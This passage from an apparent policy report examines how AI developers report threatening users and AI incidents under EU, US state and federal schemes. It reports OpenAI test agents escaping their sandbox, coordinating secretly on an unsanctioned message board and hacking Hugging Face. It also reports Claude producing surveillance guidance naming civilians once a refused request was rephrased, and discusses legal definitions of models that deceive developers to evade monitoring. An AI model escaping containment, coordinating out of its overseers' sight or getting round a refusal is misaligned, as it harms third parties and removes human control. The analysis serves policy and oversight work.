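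These numbers are invented, and only the developers could replace them with real ones. Preventing one school shooting could justify many wasted visits, but a visit can also do harm. South Korean police had a special operations unit standing by when they went to the man's home, and armed officers who expect a bomb may hurt someone who was only rude to a chatbot. People with violent thoughts may also stop confiding in a chatbot that could have directed them to help.

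Lawsuits push developers towards reporting too much. British Columbia is suing OpenAI over a warning it didn't give, while a user the police visit needlessly may never learn enough to sue. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, expects that as AI companies "become more hated" they will face more pressure to report people the police shouldn't be targeting. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* quotes him expressing some sympathy for Anthropic, since it could be liable if it kept quiet and a crime followed.

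Better reviewing helps more than a lower threshold, because it can reduce both kinds of mistake. OpenAI now has mental health and behavioural experts assess difficult cases. Reviewers would also learn faster if police told them how each referral ended. O'Leary promised to work on transparency about referrals. OpenAI could usefully start by publishing how many it makes, how long they take and how many led the police to find a real danger.

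### Prompts as evidence

Chatbot conversations have begun to appear as evidence in ordinary court cases. The Washington Post found at least 12 American criminal or civil cases in two years that used them, according to *韩国男子与Claude聊天扬言炸Anthropic公司，惊动FBI* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times (环球时报). In South Korea, a suspect in a series of killings by drugs had asked ChatGPT about the risk of dying from mixing medicines with alcohol. Police treated the questions as an important sign of intent.

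A suspicious question to an AI model is strong evidence when it matches what later happened to a victim, but weak by itself, because novelists, nurses and worried parents ask the same things. A prosecutor also has to prove who typed it, which is difficult if several people share an account or a criminal has stolen an API key. The model's replies matter too, because the user may only have been agreeing with something the model suggested.

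None of this works if the developer has already deleted the conversation, as Microsoft might have after 30 days. A developer could keep the conversations that led to a serious ban for longer, store them separately and log which employees open them. The police could then ask a judge for the rest before it is deleted.

Victims may want the same records. In April 2026 a woman whose stalker had used ChatGPT asked a California court to make OpenAI preserve his complete chat logs and tell her if he tried to use the service again, according to Hoodline (2026). She also wanted the transcripts for her safety. Futurism's *Stalker's Best Friend* reports that the man had been released from custody through a procedural error, and that her lawyer said OpenAI could help reveal "his location and plans". OpenAI said it had suspended the accounts it identified.

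If the Stored Communications Act applies, its emergency exception doesn't let OpenAI give her the messages, because she isn't a government body. Warning her only that he had come back would reveal much less and be easier to defend. The police could also read the messages and tell her what she needs to know, if they are willing.

### When the authorities are the abusers

Dissidents often can't rely on the police because the government may be using the model against them. Axios reports that Chinese officials used Claude to rate how politically sensitive people's posts were and to pick targets for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or closer monitoring. One Chinese state security bureau wrote a manual on using AI for surveillance. A developer that referred such a case to the local police would alert the government responsible for the misuse.

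In October 2026, three researchers from Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital repression, asked AI developers to notify affected communities, preserve evidence, and treat governments' pursuit of critics abroad as a separate category of threat. Their paper, *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026), draws its cases from Anthropic's September report on misuse.

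Google and Apple already warn users whom state-backed hackers have targeted, which they can do because the targets are their own customers. An exile whose name appears in someone else's Claude conversation may never have had an account, and Anthropic may have no address for them. anoni.net's *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) therefore suggests warning whole communities, in languages and formats that people can understand. By 8 November anoni.net had found no public response from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI.

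A general warning to a group such as Uyghurs in Germany may be too vague to act on and could frighten people who are in no danger. In one domestic surveillance case, Claude refused a request but, after the user rephrased it, produced guidance that named ten civilians. A developer that has names should try to reach those people. It could go through a trusted human rights group or a response team in a safe country, which can check the identities of the people named and find a way to contact them that the government isn't watching.

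The warning should leave out how the developer caught the user, since the government may read it too. The developer should save the evidence before sending the warning, because officials who learn of it may start deleting their own records. Pundyk and colleagues found no proof in Anthropic's report that the surveillance had led to physical attacks, but a developer can't wait for that proof before warning someone.

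European law makes this harder. Article 18 requires a host to inform the member state concerned, with no exception for a state whose own officials are the suspects. Some EU governments have used spyware against journalists and opposition politicians, so the problem isn't confined to dictatorships. A developer that suspects a state's officials could argue that another member state is also concerned, for instance because the victim lives there, and report to that state's prosecutors too.

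## 2025–2026: government reporting channels and deadlines for AI incidents

A developer that tells the police about a threatening user usually does so by choice. Governments have created some voluntary channels for reporting AI and cybersecurity incidents, and duties to report them with deadlines from 24 hours to 15 days. Few of these duties would require an AI developer to report an ordinary crime that a customer committed with its model.

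### Who has to report what

The EU's NIS2 directive covers the cybersecurity of organisations in important sectors, such as hospitals, power companies and cloud services. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products that contain software, and its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines in days.

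California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on "frontier" models, those trained with the most computing power. All three laws define a "critical safety incident" the same way. The last column of the table applies each rule to the case of the criminal who used a model to steal a retailer's customer records.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What they report | Deadline | The robbed retailer |
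|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Organisations in covered sectors, to a national response team or regulator | A significant incident in their own services | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later | Perhaps, but the retailer reports |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and devices, to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | A flaw that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | Only the flaw in the shop software |
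| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the most capable models, to the EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities | A serious incident | Under the code, 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Perhaps |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days | No |
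| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to an office in the state's financial regulator | The same | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers, to the emergency management agency and the attorney general | The same | 72 hours | No |

California and Illinois also set a 24-hour deadline for telling a suitable authority, such as the police, about a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

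California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The date for Illinois is less clear. BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking site, gives 1 January 2027 for the whole law, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reporting among the duties that begin a year later.

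When a reporting deadline starts running matters as much as its length. In Illinois, it starts when a developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, so developers can't wait until they have finished investigating to report. California lets developers correct a first report later. The European rules go further and call for several reports, which addresses much of the Frontier Model Forum's complaint that deadlines are set as if companies already know the cause.

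### The robbed retailer in Europe

If the retailer runs an online marketplace and is big enough for NIS2 to cover it, it has to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. For marketplaces and cloud services, an EU regulation counts an incident as significant if, for example, it could directly cost the company more than €500,000 or 5 percent of its yearly turnover, whichever is lower. Data protection law also gives the retailer 72 hours to tell the privacy regulator about the stolen records. These duties bring response teams closer to regulators than many teams would like, but they get the information to someone who can help.

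The retailer's report probably won't mention an AI model, and the model's developer has no duty under NIS2 to report a break-in at another company.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the maker of the shop software must report the flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it. An AI developer that spots the attack code can start the 24-hour period by telling the maker, but the Act doesn't require the developer to do so.

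The EU AI Act comes closest to making the developer report the theft itself. Its definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, even if the AI system led to them only indirectly. The code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches. But a lawyer could argue that there was no "incident" if the model worked as designed when the thief used it. The developer would also be the first to judge whether one retailer's loss is serious, and it has an interest in deciding that it isn't.

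### Fifty victims or a billion dollars

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
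- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with "no meaningful human oversight".

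The retailer's loss is far below a billion dollars. Even a much larger theft might not count, because a criminal who picks the target and checks the results is arguably overseeing the model. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed eight people and wounded 27, which is also below the threshold. Someone could copy the weights of an unreleased model without triggering a report, as long as nobody got hurt.

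The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that already qualifies as a critical safety incident, so it doesn't cover a user who says he is on his way to kill someone.

These laws therefore require developers to report misuse only after a disaster, for instance if a terrorist released a pathogen made with a model's help and more than 50 people became seriously ill. If the police caught the terrorist the day before the release, the developer would not have to report it. Arnold and Llerena (2026) object in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a report filed after mass harm gives the government little new information.

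A much lower threshold would also cause problems. Anthropic banned more than 832 accounts for malicious hacking in one year, and a state emergency office could do little with thousands of reports of attempted malware. The legislature could have required reports of near-disasters and stolen model weights without requiring one for every banned account.

### What a useful report contains

A California incident report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. A security team could not use any of these items to block an attacker. IRMI, an insurance publisher, quotes the same four items from New York's law, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists them for Illinois.

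CISA asks for much more in the voluntary checklist in its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025). The list includes network addresses, domain names and file fingerprints, with the times when they were active. It also includes the attacker's prompt and the model's response, the outside systems the model could reach, the kinds of victims, and how confident the sender is. Partners send this to the JCDC, the group through which CISA plans with technology companies. CISA checks the material, anonymises it and may pass it on under the Traffic Light Protocol. It may also warn victims or coordinate action against the attacker's servers.

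CISA developed the playbook through two exercises in 2024 with more than 150 participants, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Playbook to Boost AI Cybersecurity Collaboration*. CISA says Microsoft hosted the first in Virginia, where participants spent four hours on a simulated incident involving an AI-enabled system. The second focused on finance. In *Thoughts*, a blog post about the exercise, Lucas praised how CISA had run it but called "information sharing" too broad a problem. He wanted the organisers to ask what specific information each side lacks. The detailed checklist partly addresses his criticism, but it is the same for everyone, and a hospital and an AI developer lack very different information.

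The playbook covers the security of AI systems, including incidents such as a stolen access key or a jailbreak. It is less suited to a criminal with a paid account who robs a retailer, although CISA also invites partners to share malicious activity in general. It excludes risks to human life, health, property and the environment, so it doesn't cover the case of the user with the knife or that of the possible pathogen. The 2015 information-sharing Act protects senders only when they share material that counts as an indicator or a defensive measure.

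The checklist is good, but companies are not required to use it. The channel also depends on a depleted CISA and on a group that had already lost many of its outside contributors.

### A clearinghouse for software flaws

Advanced AI models can find flaws in software faster than its makers can fix them, and several companies may scan the same program and report the same flaw. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered a second voluntary channel, an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, with CISA and the National Security Agency, 30 days to form it with AI developers and infrastructure operators.

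The administration launched the coordination group on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the group includes developers of open-source AI models, whom the White House did not name. The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun receiving and ranking flaws.

*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes how the Gold Eagle clearinghouse handles flaws found by AI models. After a participant submits a flaw, Gold Eagle confirms it, removes duplicates and discloses it through a platform at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC. It then helps get fixes to the organisations that need them most urgently. People who find flaws by traditional methods still use the Carnegie Mellon platform directly.

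The order's text limits the clearinghouse to software vulnerabilities. If the criminal broke into the retailer through an unknown flaw in its shop software, the AI developer could report the flaw to Gold Eagle, and other shops might get a fix before the criminal reached them. The order doesn't mention the criminal's account, payment details or rented server. Reports of an active incident still belong in the older channels, according to Wiley Rein's alert.

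Another part of the order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but it doesn't set up a way for developers to supply evidence. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), Anthropic has committed to giving federal officials early access to threat intelligence, which could cover abusive accounts. A rival that finds the same criminal may not have made that commitment.

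Gold Eagle also can't order anyone to make the fixes it coordinates. Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first. That would be useful to a small hospital, for example, which can't install every patch at once.

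The administration has apparently not extended Gold Eagle to abusive accounts since the launch, and the proposed AI-ISAC does not yet exist. The White House task force announced in October might take up the subject, but Geller reported that some experts thought it could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. The order did give CISA a role in the clearinghouse.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

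An incident in July 2026 tested these channels, although it involved no misuse by a customer. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from its own agents.

OpenAI had been testing how well two models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests and put the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and attacked Hugging Face, apparently without any person telling them to.

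Arnold and Llerena conclude that the three state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report this. In July only California's was in force, but the shared definition makes their analysis relevant to all three. Nobody had died or suffered an injury, and the damage was nowhere near a billion dollars, which leaves only the category for deceptive models. It has three parts:

1. The model must have used deception against its developer to defeat controls or monitoring. The agents had escaped their sandbox, but they may simply have used every available means to finish the task without hiding anything.

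2. The deception must have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. This part is arguably met, because OpenAI was testing hacking skill in a closed environment and had not planned an attack on a real company.

3. The incident must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest part to satisfy, since the harm was so far from mass injury or destruction.

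Their main criticism is that a developer may need a full investigation to find out whether an event qualifies, even though the report is meant to prompt that investigation. Later evidence supports this. In August METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Secret coordination on that scale makes it easier to argue that the agents defeated OpenAI's controls. But California's 15-day reporting deadline would probably have passed, or nearly passed, before outsiders knew about the coordination.

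The voluntary channels would have worked better. OpenAI could have reported the software flaw to Gold Eagle, which had opened two days before Hugging Face's announcement, and sent the technical details of the attack to CISA. Neither would have required OpenAI to explain why the sandbox failed or how long the company took to notice, two of the questions Arnold and Llerena wanted answered.

In Europe, the code of practice's five-day reporting deadline might have applied to a serious breach. But The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had disclosed that agents had escaped tests and hacked other systems. The investigations may settle what the exemption covers.

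If the agents had broken into a Chinese company, an American state office would have been a poor place to report it. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack. It is less suited to reporting misuse, because each government may suspect that the other employs the hackers.

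### Suing a company that owned up

On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Other developers may conclude that they should say less about future incidents. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that companies which volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

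The counterargument is that victims should still be able to sue a company that discloses an incident. If disclosure gave immunity, a developer could spend less on its sandbox and escape liability by disclosing any resulting incident. A company that stays silent also risks being sued, as British Columbia's lawsuit against OpenAI shows.

Suppose, for illustration, that disclosing an incident costs a company 20 in lawsuits and lost business, and that hiding it costs 50 if someone finds out. Hiding is then cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is below 20/50, or 40 percent. A legislature could lower that threshold to 20 percent by either halving the cost of disclosure or doubling the penalty for hiding. So a state can punish bad safeguards and still encourage companies to disclose incidents, as long as it punishes concealment considerably more.

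OpenAI was unlikely to escape discovery, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in. The lawsuit probably wouldn't have led a company in that position to stay silent, but it might lead one to publish less detail or refuse an outside evaluator's request to see its records.

The calculation gives a different result for a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but didn't. If an agent escapes its sandbox and someone stops it before it reaches another company, outsiders may have only a 2 percent chance of finding out. The average loss from hiding it is then 1, so even a mild penalty for disclosure would keep the company quiet.

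Near misses are too common to ignore. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. They compared incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine, and found agreement in the research literature that people who report their own near misses should not be punished.

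### One system for learning and another for blame

Wei and Heim argue that a reporting system can rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two need opposite designs. Pilots and other aviation staff can report safety problems to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Reports of serious crashes are compulsory and go through separate channels.

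The state AI laws resemble the compulsory half of that arrangement. Illinois developers must report to the attorney general, and New York's reports go to a financial regulator. NIS2 also requires companies to report, but reporting doesn't in itself increase their liability. They can still be liable for whatever caused the incident.

Compulsory reporting can change behaviour. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's finding that complaints about identity theft fell by 10.1 percent on average when American states required companies to report data breaches to attorneys general. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent. The AI laws exempt thefts of model weights that haven't yet hurt anyone, which looks like a similar gap.

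AI companies probably would not take to a voluntary system as pilots did. American railways copied the aviation model, also with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim point out that AI developers compete fiercely and that their staff have almost no unions, whereas unions help to run some of the other aviation programmes. Their study excludes attacks on AI systems, so it applies better to accidents like OpenAI's than to jailbreaks or stolen keys.

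Most reports of aircraft hitting birds and other animals reach the regulator through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Wei and Heim report that air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of reports and added information to another 7 percent. A system for AI misuse would likewise need to take reports from both victims and developers.

### Borrowing from the disclosure of software flaws

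Before any of these American AI laws existed, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early warning system based on how researchers report software flaws. A "finder", such as a developer or an outside researcher, discovers that a model can do something dangerous and tells a government coordinator. The coordinator passes important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can prepare, before the public learns about the capability.

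Suppose a developer finds before release that its model can break into the control software of water plants. Under this proposal, the coordinator would alert the agency responsible for water, which could work with the developer to find and fix vulnerable plants before criminals got a similar model. Gold Eagle handles individual flaws in much the same way, but it doesn't handle information about what a model can do in general.

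O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to choose the coordinator and strengthen the duty to report. They also warned that vague definitions would lead some companies to report everything to avoid liability, and others to report too little for fear that the legal protections wouldn't cover them. The state laws avoided over-reporting by setting the threshold so high that very few incidents qualify.

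The plan is about dangerous models. It would need to work much faster to deal with dangerous users, because the server addresses they use go out of date sooner than information about what a model can do.

Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, think borrowing of this kind is "doomed to fail". Cybersecurity teams can usually examine the faulty part of a program, but an outsider often can't reproduce an attack on a model without seeing the model or its data, which the owner wants to keep secret. An attack may also work on many companies' models, so it isn't clear who should fix it. Forms for reporting AI accidents don't solve the problem. A draft standard based on OECD work has 29 fields about the harm and its victims, and none about the attacker. Bieringer and colleagues recommend an independent third party to oversee reports and guide the organisations involved.

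The objection is strong for jailbreaks, which often work on several developers' models and which no single patch can fix. It is weaker for most evidence in a misuse case, because existing response teams already know how to handle server addresses and malicious files and would need help mainly with the prompts.
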